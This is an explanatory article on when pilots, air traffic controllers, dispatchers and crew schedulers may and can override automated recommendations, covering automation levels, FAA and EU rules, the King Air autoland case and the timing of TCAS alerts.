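# Operator overrides of automated recommendations in time-critical operations

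## Who the operators are and what it means to override a machine

An operator override is a deliberate decision by the person on duty to decline, change, stop or overpower what an automated system proposes or does. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight dispatchers and airline crew schedulers all face that decision, often with little time to make it. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, defines automation broadly as any function that a device or system accomplishes independently and that a human formerly carried out. Both an autopilot and a program that proposes a route around a storm fit that definition. What a person can do to override either one depends a good deal on the job.

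### The four jobs

A pilot decides how the aircraft flies, and whether to continue, divert or land. On a modern airliner, the autopilot and the flight management system, a computer that stores the route and guides the aircraft along it, do most of the routine work while the pilots supervise. Pilots may have half an hour to discuss a diversion for weather, but only seconds to respond to a command from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which directs them to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The important quantity is the time budget, which is the time between a warning or recommendation and the last moment when a different action can still work.

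Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart and in sequence. Their radar systems include a short-term conflict alert, which projects the tracks of nearby aircraft forward and sounds when two of them seem likely to come too close. These alerts give up to two minutes' notice, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, and the controller has to assess the situation and act at once.

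Other software for controllers works much further ahead. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced that the agency had hired the company Air Space Intelligence in June 2026 to supply new traffic management software. Part of it is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace Routing Trajectories), which the magazine Flying described before its launch as a planning tool for airspace at 24,000 feet and above. It predicts weather and congestion so that planners can reduce traffic before an area overloads. Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft and make the final decision on SMART's proposals, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026). By November 12 the system covered all 22 US en route centers, the facilities that handle aircraft in cruise, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*.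 Since its start over Washington on September 21, it had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). That figure counts only reroutes that went ahead, so calculating a refusal rate would also require the number SMART proposed.

Flight dispatchers plan flights from the ground and monitor them until landing. In Alaska Airlines' *Alaska dispatchers and Silicon Valley are revolutionizing more efficient, sustainable ways*, longtime dispatcher Brad Ward describes the work as selecting the route, determining the fuel and working around weather. Much of this happens in the hours before departure. Alaska's dispatchers use Flyways, a route-planning program made by Air Space Intelligence, and Fortune (2021) gave two reasons why they reject its routes. The program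 may direct an aircraft toward a storm that it forecasts will dissipate in time, and the dispatcher may not want to rely on the forecast. The dispatcher may also reject a more efficient route knowing that the FAA prefers certain others.

Alaska Airlines expected dispatchers to accept more of the program's recommendations as they got used to it. Such a rise could mean that dispatchers were coming to trust the recommendations as much as their quality warranted, or that they had stopped checking them. The dispatchers were wary at first. Bret Peyton of Alaska Airlines recalled in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that it took a while to convince them that the software was "a decision-making aid".

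Crew schedulers assign pilots and cabin crew to flights. They have days to build next month's roster, but when a storm closes an airport and leaves crews in the wrong cities with their legal working hours running out, the schedulers have to reassign them before the next departures. Airlines call this crew recovery. Optimisation software proposes the reassignments, and schedulers may have anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours for each one.

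### Warnings, recommendations and automatic actions

A conflict alert is a warning that draws attention to a danger and leaves the response to the controller. A Flyways route is a recommendation, a proposed action that takes effect only if a person carries it out or approves it. In an automatic action, the machine brakes, descends or sends the message by itself.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked out what separates a warning from an automatic action, using a car whose driver has failed to brake behind a sharply slowing vehicle. Let *a* be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, *b* the probability that it correctly detects the driver's inaction, and *r* the probability that the driver responds to a warning in a way that works. If the computer's two checks fail independently of each other, the chances of preventing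 the crash are:

- with a warning: *a* × *b* × *r*
- with automatic braking: *a* × *b*

If *a* is 0.95, *b* is 0.99 and *r* is 0.8, the warning prevents about 75% of crashes and automatic braking about 94%. Because *r* cannot exceed 1, the warning can never prevent more crashes than automatic braking.

False alarms complicate the comparison. When the road is safe, the computer is as likely to issue a needless warning as to brake needlessly, but a needless warning annoys the driver and reduces trust, while needless braking risks a rear-end collision. The driver's freedom not to respond lowers the warning's success rate in real danger, but it also makes a false warning mostly harmless. Waiting for better data would reduce false alarms but leave the driver less time to react to true ones.

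### Forms of override

The simplest way to override a recommendation is to decline it, as when a dispatcher reads the proposed route and files another. An operator can also modify a recommendation, as when a controller accepts a suggested turn but makes it twenty degrees instead of ten. Dismissing an alarm is a borderline case. A bare alarm recommends no specific action, so the operator has nothing to decline, but a ground-proximity warning of "pull up" does recommend one.

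To override a machine that is already acting, the operator has to disconnect it or overpower it. On December 20, 2025, two pilots flying over Colorado chose not to disconnect an emergency system that had taken control of their aircraft. Their Beechcraft King Air B200, which carried no passengers, had lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged by itself, chose an airport near Denver, flew there and landed. The pilots could have cancelled it at any point. The company that managed the aircraft said they left it on because of cloud, icing, mountains, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the system's "all-or-nothing" design, and that they stood ready to take over.

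Overpowering means pushing against a system that stays engaged. Inagaki and Sheridan describe a car that resists the driver's lane change when it detects a faster vehicle coming up alongside. In one version, the steering wheel stiffens but gives way to extra force; in the other, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. Aircraft can likewise have a soft limit, which resists the pilot but yields to enough force, or a hard limit, which does not yield to the normal flight controls.

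### Consent, veto and the levels of automation

How an operator overrides a machine depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. The machine either waits for approval, which is called consent, or acts unless a person stops it in time, which is called veto.

Both arrangements fall on a ten-level scale that engineers usually trace to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which dealt with the remote control of underwater vehicles. A US National Research Council panel later applied the scale to air traffic in *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). The table applies seven of the ten levels to two airliners at 35,000 feet on crossing routes, which will pass too close to each other in eight minutes.

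| Level | What the computer does | The two airliners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The controller spots the conflict on radar and works out a solution |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few options | The screen lists a climb for one aircraft and a turn or a slower speed for the other |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen proposes a ten-degree right turn; the controller issues that instruction or a different one |
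| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The controller presses a key and the computer sends the turn to the cockpit |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The turn goes out in thirty seconds unless the controller cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | The turn goes out and the screen reports it |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the human | The turn goes out, and the controller may never learn of it |

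At level 5 the system acts only with the controller's consent, and at level 6 it acts unless the controller vetoes the action in time. The two screens could look almost identical. But if a phone call distracts the controller for forty seconds, at level 5 the aircraft keep converging with most of the eight minutes left, while at level 6 one of them has received an instruction that no human has considered. From level 7 upward, the system acts before the controller can decline, so the controller can only send a second instruction to undo the first, when the aircraft is already turning.

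At the lower levels, a controller can speak the suggested instruction over the radio or send it with a single keystroke by data link, a text channel to the cockpit. The National Research Council panel advised speaking it, or otherwise carrying it out by hand, because doing so encourages the controller to review the computer's suggestion. For similar reasons, the panel advised that a message affecting control of the aircraft should enter the flight management system only when the pilot actively loads it. With both steps in place, either the controller or the pilot can stop an instruction.

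The panel also thought the right level depends on the stakes. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable results, so a computer can safely do it alone. The result of an instruction to turn is less certain, since the crew may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. For riskier tasks like this, the panel recommended that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4), unless designers could show how they would prevent loss of vigilance and skill.

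A single number can mislead, however, because a system may automate one part of a task heavily and another hardly at all. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A conflict alert, for example, automates much of the analysis but leaves the choice of action to the operator.

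European planners use a shorter scale based on the controller's role. In the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, the controller begins as an "enhanced decision-maker" who chooses among options, then becomes a "director" who improves the computer's solution and has the final say, a "supervisor" who decides which aircraft the automation will handle, and finally a "safeguarder" of a system that runs by itself. The target date is 2035 for the director role and 2045 for the safeguarder role in certain phases of flight. A supervisor can override a decision that is inappropriate because the automation lacks some operational knowledge. This is a sensible rule for when to step in, but it assumes that the supervisor knows what the automation has left out. At the safeguarder stage, the system detects when it is nearing its design limits and suggests handing work back to the controller.

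### Permission, ability and responsibility

Official descriptions of these systems often state that the human keeps final authority. This means the operator is permitted to override the machine, but it does not establish whether they are able to or who is accountable for the result. An operator can have any two of permission, ability and accountability without the third.

A pilot who receives a TCAS command to descend is physically able to climb and is responsible for the outcome, but lacks permission because international procedures forbid manoeuvring against the command. Inagaki and Sheridan describe an operator who has full authority over a system and understands the situation perfectly, but is unable to act because there is too little time. People may still blame the operator after an accident, but Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that it is wise to do so only because the operator had authority.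 In much of Europe, a dispatcher may reject a computed route and is able to file another, but the captain and the airline, not the dispatcher, are generally legally responsible for the flight.

The King Air pilots were allowed to cancel the automatic landing but needed special authority to leave it on. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the flight manual restricted the system to emergencies in which the pilots were incapacitated, and the company relied on the captain's power to depart from any rule in an emergency. Garmin, the manufacturer, had certified the system to lower reliability standards than an airliner's automatic landing equipment, reasoning that an aircraft with no working pilot would probably crash without it. Conscious pilots, however, could fly the aircraft themselves.

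The pilots' ability to supervise the system was also limited. One pilot said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled the whole system. The software could not break off a bad landing and go around for another attempt, and the flight manual did not mention this. The Air Current judged that if the landing had failed, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise the system properly.

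### Mistaken overrides, missed overrides and slow responses

An operator makes a mistaken override by rejecting a correct recommendation, and a missed override by accepting a wrong one. In the storm example, if the dispatcher routes the flight around the storm and it clears when predicted, the override was mistaken and the airline has burned extra fuel. If the dispatcher accepts the direct route and the storm is still there, the aircraft flies into it because of a missed override.

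These labels describe how an override turned out, not whether the decision was sensible. If meeting the storm would be fifty times as bad as taking the detour, the detour is worth taking whenever the chance that the forecast is wrong exceeds 2%. A dispatcher who follows that rule is deciding sensibly, even though many of the overrides will turn out to be mistaken. So a high share of mistaken overrides is weak evidence of poor judgement until somebody has compared the consequences of each kind of error.

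Both terms apply only to people who made a decision. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish acting late, as when a driver has not yet braked, from acting wrongly, as when a driver steers into the path of a faster car. An operator may be late because they missed the alert, found it unclear, or thought the danger was further off than it was. None of these delays is a refusal, though each can look exactly like one in recorded data.

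Conflict with the machine can itself cause such a delay. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, report an experiment at the French aerospace institute ISAE in which operators and their automated vehicles came into conflict over authority. The operators' attention narrowed and they kept doing what they had been doing, which is different from considering the machine's action and rejecting it.

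Counting slow responses as overrides would therefore inflate the apparent override rate and overstate the danger of overriding, because people who respond late have almost always run short of time. Under veto, the log can instead overstate agreement. If a controller misses the thirty-second countdown, the instruction is logged as unopposed even though the controller never approved it. Over Colorado, the King Air's automatic radio calls announced "pilot incapacitation", and the management company later had to explain that two conscious pilots had been watching the system and had decided to let it land.

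## What the law lets pilots, controllers, dispatchers and schedulers decide

The King Air crew needed emergency authority to leave an automated system on, but operators usually need no special authority to reject an automated recommendation, because a route on a dispatcher's screen or a turn suggested to a controller is not a legal order. However, pilots must follow a TCAS command, and the FAA has barred its oceanic controllers from dismissing most of the conflicts their software predicts. Otherwise, the rules mainly set out which person decides. Many of them are older than the software, including the FAA's basic rule on dispatchers, which dates from 1964.

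### Pilots

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot in command (on an airliner, the captain) directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority on it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any rule in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires. The FAA can then ask for a written report.

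Most overrides do not require emergency authority. A captain who dislikes the descent the autopilot is flying can disconnect it and fly a different one within the controller's clearance, without declaring an emergency. Emergency authority matters when the better action, such as leaving an assigned altitude before the controller agrees, would break a rule.

Airline captains have a broader emergency power under *§ 121.557* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which allows them to take any action they consider necessary when an emergency requires an immediate decision. They may depart from weather minimums, prescribed operating procedures and the FAA's regulations generally, to the extent that safety requires. A captain could therefore switch off an automatic system in an emergency without breaching airline procedures that require crews to keep it engaged. The same section requires whoever declares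 the emergency to send in a written report of any deviation through the airline's operations manager, whether or not the FAA asks for one.

European law is similar but worded differently. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012), which sets out the common European rules of the air, gives the captain final authority over the "disposition of the aircraft". The UK CAA's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, the British regulator's copy of one of those rules, lets the captain depart from the rules when safety makes it "absolutely necessary". The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, a copy of another, makes the captain responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, including a manoeuvre based on a resolution advisory, even if the captain had the right of way.

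A captain has final authority over the aircraft but not over the airspace around it. A captain who wants another route has to ask the controller, who may answer "unable".

### Dispatchers

For scheduled US airline flights, the FAA's *§ 121.533 Responsibility for operational control* makes the dispatcher and the captain jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight. After departure, the captain is in command, while the dispatcher monitors the flight and passes on safety information. The dispatcher must also cancel the flight or redispatch it (release it again on a new plan) if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot operate or continue safely as planned.

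The captain and the dispatcher exercise their joint responsibility by both signing the dispatch release. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release*, they may sign only if both believe that the flight can be made safely, so either can block the release. The dispatcher may let somebody else sign for a particular flight, but may not delegate the authority to dispatch. That wording seems hard to reconcile with route software that releases flights by itself, however good its routes are.

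A dispatcher has a statutory ground for withholding a signature only when safety is in question, and a large share of route disagreements are about other things. When a dispatcher thinks a recommended route is safe but will waste fuel, or that the FAA will reject it, the dispatcher's freedom to refuse depends on the airline's own policy.

On charter flights, which the FAA calls supplemental operations, the airline's director of operations, rather than a dispatcher, shares responsibility for the flight with the captain. The director may delegate the work of starting, diverting or ending a flight but remains responsible for it.

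Dispatchers have less authority in an emergency. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency that needs an immediate decision must tell the captain, find out what the captain has decided and have the decision recorded. Asked whether a dispatcher could also declare an emergency independently, the FAA (2010) answered that a dispatcher may not do so against the captain's determination. The dispatcher may declare the emergency and take whatever action seems necessary only when unable to reach the captain or after losing contact.

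Such cases should be rare, because an airline must show that it has two-way communication over the entire route before it can operate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.99 Communications facilities* requires links between aircraft and dispatch office that are rapid and reliable in normal conditions. The dispatcher can therefore act alone only when equipment that the law requires has failed.

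### Controllers

A controller's authority comes mostly from an operating manual, Order JO 7110.65, whose latest revision took effect on July 9 (FAA, 2026). The FAA's *Chapter 1. General* requires controllers to use their best judgement in situations the order does not cover. Even in situations it covers, the FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control* requires them to put separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts first, but lets them rank everything else as the situation requires.

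Under the same chapter, controllers are to use automated procedures in preference to others when workload, communications and equipment permit. This preference concerns which method to use, and a busy controller can set it aside.

A controller who thinks an aircraft is too close to terrain, an obstruction or another aircraft must immediately issue a safety alert to the pilot, whether the controller noticed the danger on the radar display or learned of it from an automatic warning. If the conflict is with another aircraft, the controller should also suggest a way to avoid it, such as a turn or a climb, when feasible. After that, it is "solely the pilot's prerogative" to decide what to do, if anything, according to a note in *2-1-6. SAFETY ALERT*.

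The controller's duty with most of the software's own alerts is to examine them. The FAA's *Section 13. Automation* requires controllers to evaluate the reason for a conflict alert without delay and take appropriate action, and lets them suppress the display of a specific alert between specific aircraft. The air traffic procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, are similar (Doc 4444). Controllers of domestic cruising traffic also have a conflict probe, which compares the expected paths of aircraft further into the future. Under the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, they are again to evaluate each alert and take appropriate action as early as practical.

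Oceanic controllers have had much less freedom. In the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014), an earlier edition of the order, they must assume that the probe's separation calculations are accurate and "must not override" it except in four situations:

- the controller is applying a separation standard that the probe does not recognise
- the controller has already acted to resolve the conflict and has ensured separation
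- another sector or facility has taken over responsibility for control
- the facility's own directives allow it

Controllers may not use other tools, such as the display's range and bearing measurements, to contradict the conflict probe on a standard that it supports. The current edition of the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* still lists the paragraph on oceanic conflict detection, and a later unofficial copy, *13-2-2. CONFLICT DETECTION AND RESOLUTION*, has the same limits.

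The order gives no reason for the difference, but a likely one is that much oceanic airspace lies beyond radar, so a controller there has less independent evidence to contradict the calculation. The controller cannot dismiss a predicted conflict but still chooses how to resolve it, and can test a proposed clearance on the probe before issuing it. The FAA also warns in the order that out-of-date flight data can make the probe's results misleading, and it makes controllers responsible for the accuracy of the data they enter. A controller who suspects a false conflict can therefore correct the data and let the probe recalculate.

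When a pilot reports following a TCAS command or a terrain warning, the controller may not issue instructions that contradict the manoeuvre. Once the manoeuvre begins, the controller is also no longer responsible for providing standard separation between that aircraft and others until, for example, the aircraft has returned to its assigned altitude.

Controllers have had less freedom to refuse a supervisor than to question an alert. Under *Article 65 of the 2009 ATC/TMC/NOTAM Contract* (2016), published by the US controllers' union, NATCA, a controller complies with the agency's instructions when there is a difference of professional opinion, and the agency assumes responsibility for its decision. A dispatcher who thinks a flight is unsafe, by contrast, can stop it by not signing.

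### Crew schedulers and the crews they assign

The FAA licenses dispatchers but not crew schedulers. Its duty-time rules, known as Part 117, divide decisions between the airline and the crew member and give schedulers no authority of their own. A scheduler who accepts or rejects an assignment proposed by software acts for the airline and has as much discretion as the airline grants.

Flight crew members have a legal right, and sometimes a duty, to stop an assignment. Under section 117.5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an airline may not assign a duty period to a crew member who reports for it too fatigued to work safely, and the crew member may not accept it. The airline also may not let crew members continue once they report that they are too fatigued to do so. Every crew member must state before the flight that they are fit for duty.

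A pilot asked the FAA whether someone who would have been awake for 18 hours by the end of a flight could declare themselves fit. In its *Clarification of fitness for duty standards under 14 C.F.R. § 117.5*, the FAA declined to set a limit at 18 hours, or even at 24, because science offered no objective standard for measuring fatigue. Each crew member has to judge whether they can perform the assigned duties "at the highest level of safety", taking into account how long they have been awake, the length and difficulty of the assignment and how they usually react to fatigue. A pilot can therefore be unfit for a night flight even when an optimiser shows that it fits within every legal limit.

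Extensions to these duty periods matter most during crew recovery. Under 14 C.F.R. § 117.19, the captain and the airline may extend a flight duty period by up to two hours if unforeseen circumstances arise before takeoff. An extension of more than 30 minutes may occur only once before the crew member receives a prescribed long rest. The circumstances must justify the length of the extension. In a letter to Manuel Garciglia, the FAA said that a five-minute air traffic delay, for example, would not justify a two-hour extension.

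The captain and the airline must both agree to an extension. The same letter describes an extension as "almost always optional", since they could cancel the flight instead. The FAA (2014) told a union lawyer that a captain may refuse for reasons other than fatigue without violating Part 117, although the rules neither prohibit nor require discipline by the airline.

Short extensions are less clear-cut. Asked about an airline that treated all extensions under 30 minutes as approved in advance, the FAA replied that they still required concurrence. But the FAA also accepts the captain's statement of fitness for that flight as agreement to an extension of 30 minutes or less. A captain who signs the usual form has therefore agreed to up to an extra half hour, perhaps without thinking about it.

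In *Title 14 CFR Part 117 Flight Duty Period and Flight Time Limitation* (2026), a notice to its inspectors, the FAA reserved the decision on whether the circumstances behind an extension were within the airline's control. If they were, the airline has 30 days to take corrective action. The FAA can also examine an airline's choice not to avoid an extension by changing crews. A scheduler who approves an extension because the software ranked it first may therefore leave the airline to explain why it did not use a reserve crew.

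### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, unlike these American rules, deals specifically with artificial intelligence. Its Article 14 comes closest in law to a general right of override. It requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and interpret their output correctly. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

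Article 14 of the EU AI Act barely applies to aviation directly. Aircraft and air traffic systems have their own safety legislation, and Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components. Until such rules exist, a pilot or controller cannot rely on Article 14 to be able to override an automated recommendation. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity, but not air traffic control or flight planning.

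Crew scheduling comes closer to qualifying, because the list covers AI that allocates work based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics. A program that chose pilots by their sickness records or past willingness to accept extra flights would probably qualify, but one that used only location, aircraft qualifications and remaining legal hours probably would not. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines also put some forms of mathematical optimisation outside the Act's definition of AI, which may exclude much traditional crew-recovery software.

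The 2024 text set a starting date of August 2, 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, including those in employment, and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest.

### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is responsible for detailed aviation rules. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts AI systems by how much authority the human keeps.

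| Level | What the AI does | Human authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the human choose a decision or action | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts as the human directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the human supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the human when needed | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

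A route recommendation that a dispatcher can accept or reject would belong at level 1B. The important step for overrides is from 2A to 2B. At 2A the system helps the human achieve their own goal, and the human can take back any part of the work. At 2B the two share a goal and divide the decisions, so some decisions take effect unless the human steps in. By 3A, as at SESAR's safeguarder stage, the human depends on the machine to detect when it needs human help.

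In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, and took comments until February 10, 2026. As a consultation text, it gives pilots and controllers no new power to refuse automated recommendations. The proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, where human authority is weakest. It sets general specifications, including how people and systems should work together, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

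### A disputed route, from planning to emergency

Suppose a program recommends a direct route from Denver to Atlanta, past a line of thunderstorms that it predicts will weaken within two hours. The dispatcher and the captain both doubt the forecast. US rules let them use another route without showing that the program is wrong. The decision is more complicated if only one of them trusts the program.

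| Stage | Who may refuse | Who answers for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and release | Either, by not signing | Both jointly |
| In flight | Either, if they think the flight cannot finish safely; the captain may continue if nothing is safer | The captain for the safety of the flight; the dispatcher for monitoring it and passing on information |
| Emergency, with contact | The captain | The captain; the dispatcher for giving warning and having the decision recorded |
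| Emergency, without contact | The captain in the aircraft; the dispatcher may act from the ground | Each for their own actions |

Before departure, either the captain or the dispatcher can block a plan they think is unsafe. If the captain accepts the direct route but the dispatcher thinks it is unsafe, the flight cannot leave on that plan. They have to find a route that both consider safe, wait for the storms to clear, or cancel the flight.

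Suppose both sign, but an hour after takeoff the storms are as strong as before, and the dispatcher concludes that the flight can no longer reach Atlanta safely. Under section 121.627 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the captain may not continue towards Atlanta, even if the captain disagrees with the dispatcher, unless the captain believes that there is no safer procedure. Continuing for that reason counts as an emergency, which the captain and dispatcher may then have to report.

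The rule concerns whether the flight can be completed safely, so a storm on the planned route does not by itself prevent a flight to Atlanta. The dispatcher and the captain may agree on a longer route, which a controller must then approve. If the controller refuses it because of other traffic, the captain can request an alternative or, if the danger is immediate, use emergency authority.

If the aircraft flies into the storm, the dispatcher and the captain will both have signed a statement that they believed the flight was safe. The program's forecast may help explain why they believed this, but they are still responsible for that judgment. The airline is responsible too, because section 121.533 gives it responsibility for operational control. These rules assign no responsibility to the program or the company that made it.

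## How much time is left for a human decision

The dispatcher and the captain of the Denver flight had an hour or more to disagree with the route program. A pilot who receives a TCAS command has seconds. Legal authority is of little use to somebody whose time runs out first, and a simple subtraction shows whether it will:

slack = warning horizon − (noticing + judging + commanding + taking effect)

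The warning horizon runs from the alert to the event the operator is trying to prevent. Subtracting the last term, the time the action needs to take effect, gives the time budget. Subtracting the other three terms as well gives the slack, which shows whether a person could use that budget. An override can work only if the slack is positive. If it is negative, the operator can still press a button or pull a lever, but the result comes too late.

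### Where the seconds go

How quickly an operator notices a problem depends partly on the display. TCAS updates its tracks of nearby aircraft about once a second, while ground radar typically takes 4 to 10 seconds, so a controller may be looking at a position that is already several seconds old. An operator who was already following the situation can judge it faster than one who first has to work out why the alarm sounded.

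A pilot with a hand on the controls can act on a decision almost immediately. A controller has to wait for a gap on the frequency, speak the instruction, listen to the pilot read it back and correct any mistake. Handovers between controllers make the delay worse, because an urgent call from the first controller may not reach a crew that is changing frequency, and the second controller may not yet have looked at the aircraft.

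A text message by data link avoids the crowded radio frequency but can take far longer than a voice call. RCP 240, an international performance standard for oceanic traffic, allows 240 seconds for a controller to send a message and receive the crew's answer. That is tolerable when aircraft are many minutes apart, but too slow to prevent a collision.

These delays add up across the controller and the flight crew. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air traffic management organisation, describes the response to a short-term conflict alert as two loosely coupled loops, one around the controller on the ground and one around the crew in the air. Each step has preconditions, and some delays are fixed while others vary. The controller cannot shorten the crew's loop and often cannot tell which step the crew has reached.

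### The TCAS calculation

TCAS normally issues its command, called a resolution advisory (RA), 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, with more warning at higher altitudes. In the standard model of a pilot's response, the pilot begins the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, with an acceleration of 0.25 g.

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) calculated how long a level aircraft takes to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute after TCAS commands it. That rate is 25 feet per second, and accelerating at 0.25 g adds about 8 feet per second every second, so the aircraft needs 3.1 seconds to reach it. Including the 5 seconds of reaction time, the total is 8.1 seconds. By then the aircraft has descended only about 39 feet, and it descends another 25 feet each second after that.

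The pilot also needs time to build up a safe vertical gap, and TCAS aims for 300 to 600 feet at most altitudes. The same arithmetic gives the time one aircraft would take to produce that gap. The table assumes that both aircraft start at the same height and only one of them maneuvers.

| Altitude (feet) | Warning (seconds) | Gap sought (feet) | Time to gain it after reacting (seconds) | Slack after a 5-second reaction (seconds) |
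|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000–42,000 | 35 | 600 | 25.6 | 4.4 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 30 | 400 | 17.6 | 7.4 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 25 | 350 | 15.6 | 4.4 |
| 2,350 above ground to 5,000 | 20 | 300 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 15 | 300 | 13.6 | −3.6 |

In every band, the pilot has less than eight seconds to reconsider. The negative number at the bottom overstates the danger, because aircraft are rarely at exactly the same height when the alert begins, and because two aircraft with TCAS coordinate their commands so that one goes up and the other down. If both crews respond, each has to climb or descend only 150 feet, and the slack in the lowest band rises to about 2.4 seconds. But a crew that stops to think then uses up the other crew's margin too.

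The 5 seconds is an assumption about how people respond, like the reaction time Boeing assumed for 737 MAX pilots. Radar recordings show that many crews fall short of the standard response. TCAS usually helps them notice an RA by issuing a traffic advisory, a warning that an RA may follow, 10 to 15 seconds beforehand. The crew can use that time to look at the display and get their hands on the controls. However, if the other aircraft turns or climbs suddenly, the RA may come with less warning than usual and no traffic advisory.

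A crew may have to react twice. If the other aircraft's movements make the first command ineffective, TCAS can reverse it, and the model then assumes a 2.5-second reaction time and an acceleration of a third of a g. Going from a 1,500-foot-per-minute climb to an equally fast descent takes 4.7 seconds at that acceleration, or 7.2 seconds including the reaction time. A pilot who is still weighing up the first command when the second arrives is already well behind the model's timing.

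Many resolution advisories (RAs) end before a careful person would have finished thinking about them. Michalski and Drozdowski analysed 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least 8 seconds, leaving out shorter ones because the pilot might have had no opportunity to respond. Of these, 172 lasted less than 12 seconds and 363, or about three in ten, lasted less than 16. The durations are approximate because the radar data came in 4-second steps.

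TCAS could not easily give pilots much more time by warning earlier. It normally issues no RA against an aircraft more than 12 nautical miles away, and at the highest closing speed it is designed for, 1,200 knots, two aircraft cover that distance in 36 seconds. Warning earlier would also produce more alerts for aircraft that were going to miss each other anyway. A newer system, ACAS Xa, which the EU (2025) now accepts as an alternative to the current version of TCAS, chooses its alerts from tables based on the probable movements of both aircraft. It tends to warn earlier in dangerous encounters and wait in harmless ones, but on average its alerts come within 3 seconds of those from TCAS.

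Another approach is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. On Airbus aircraft with this function, an engaged autopilot follows the RA while the pilot monitors it and can disconnect it. The design standard allows the autopilot a delay of up to 3, 4 or 5 seconds, with accelerations of 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 g respectively. Each pairing brings the aircraft to 1,500 feet per minute in about 8 seconds, so the autopilot only has to match a good pilot, but it must do so every time. The pilot's role changes more than the timing does, because the aircraft now follows the RA unless the pilot intervenes.

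### Adding a controller

Suppose the two aircraft have no TCAS and the crew depend on a controller who first notices the danger 35 seconds before the aircraft meet. The controller takes 3 seconds to decide and 5 seconds to give the instruction, both optimistic estimates. With the crew's 8.1 seconds, 16.1 seconds pass before the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and 18.9 remain. The aircraft moves about 510 feet vertically, less than TCAS's 600-foot target at high altitude. If the radar picture was 4 seconds old, it moves only about 410 feet.

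With 15 seconds of warning, the controller's instruction is almost useless. Deciding, speaking and reacting take 13 seconds, and the aircraft moves only about 16 feet in the remaining 2. This is the practical reason for letting an onboard machine decide in the last few seconds, regardless of how good the controller's judgement is.

Controllers therefore need their own alert much sooner, so the short-term conflict alert can give up to 2 minutes' notice. If a controller gets the full 2 minutes and wants 1,000 feet between the aircraft, the same allowances for speaking and reacting leave just over a minute, which is long enough to look at the surrounding traffic and choose between a turn and a climb.

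The controller often has much less time. Designers would like the ground alert to sound at least 30 seconds before any resolution advisory (RA), but a sudden manoeuvre can delay it until after the RA has begun. Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud (2010), in *PASS Final report*, used incident records and radar data to simulate the ground alert working alongside airborne collision avoidance. Every ground alert configuration they tested overlapped with the airborne system to some degree. They concluded that tuning the alert could not solve the problem by itself, but that suitable controller procedures could limit it.

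Aveneau and colleagues found that air traffic organisations could set the system to warn of all losses of separation or only serious ones. Warning of all losses protects separation better but produces unnecessary alerts, which take up controllers' time.

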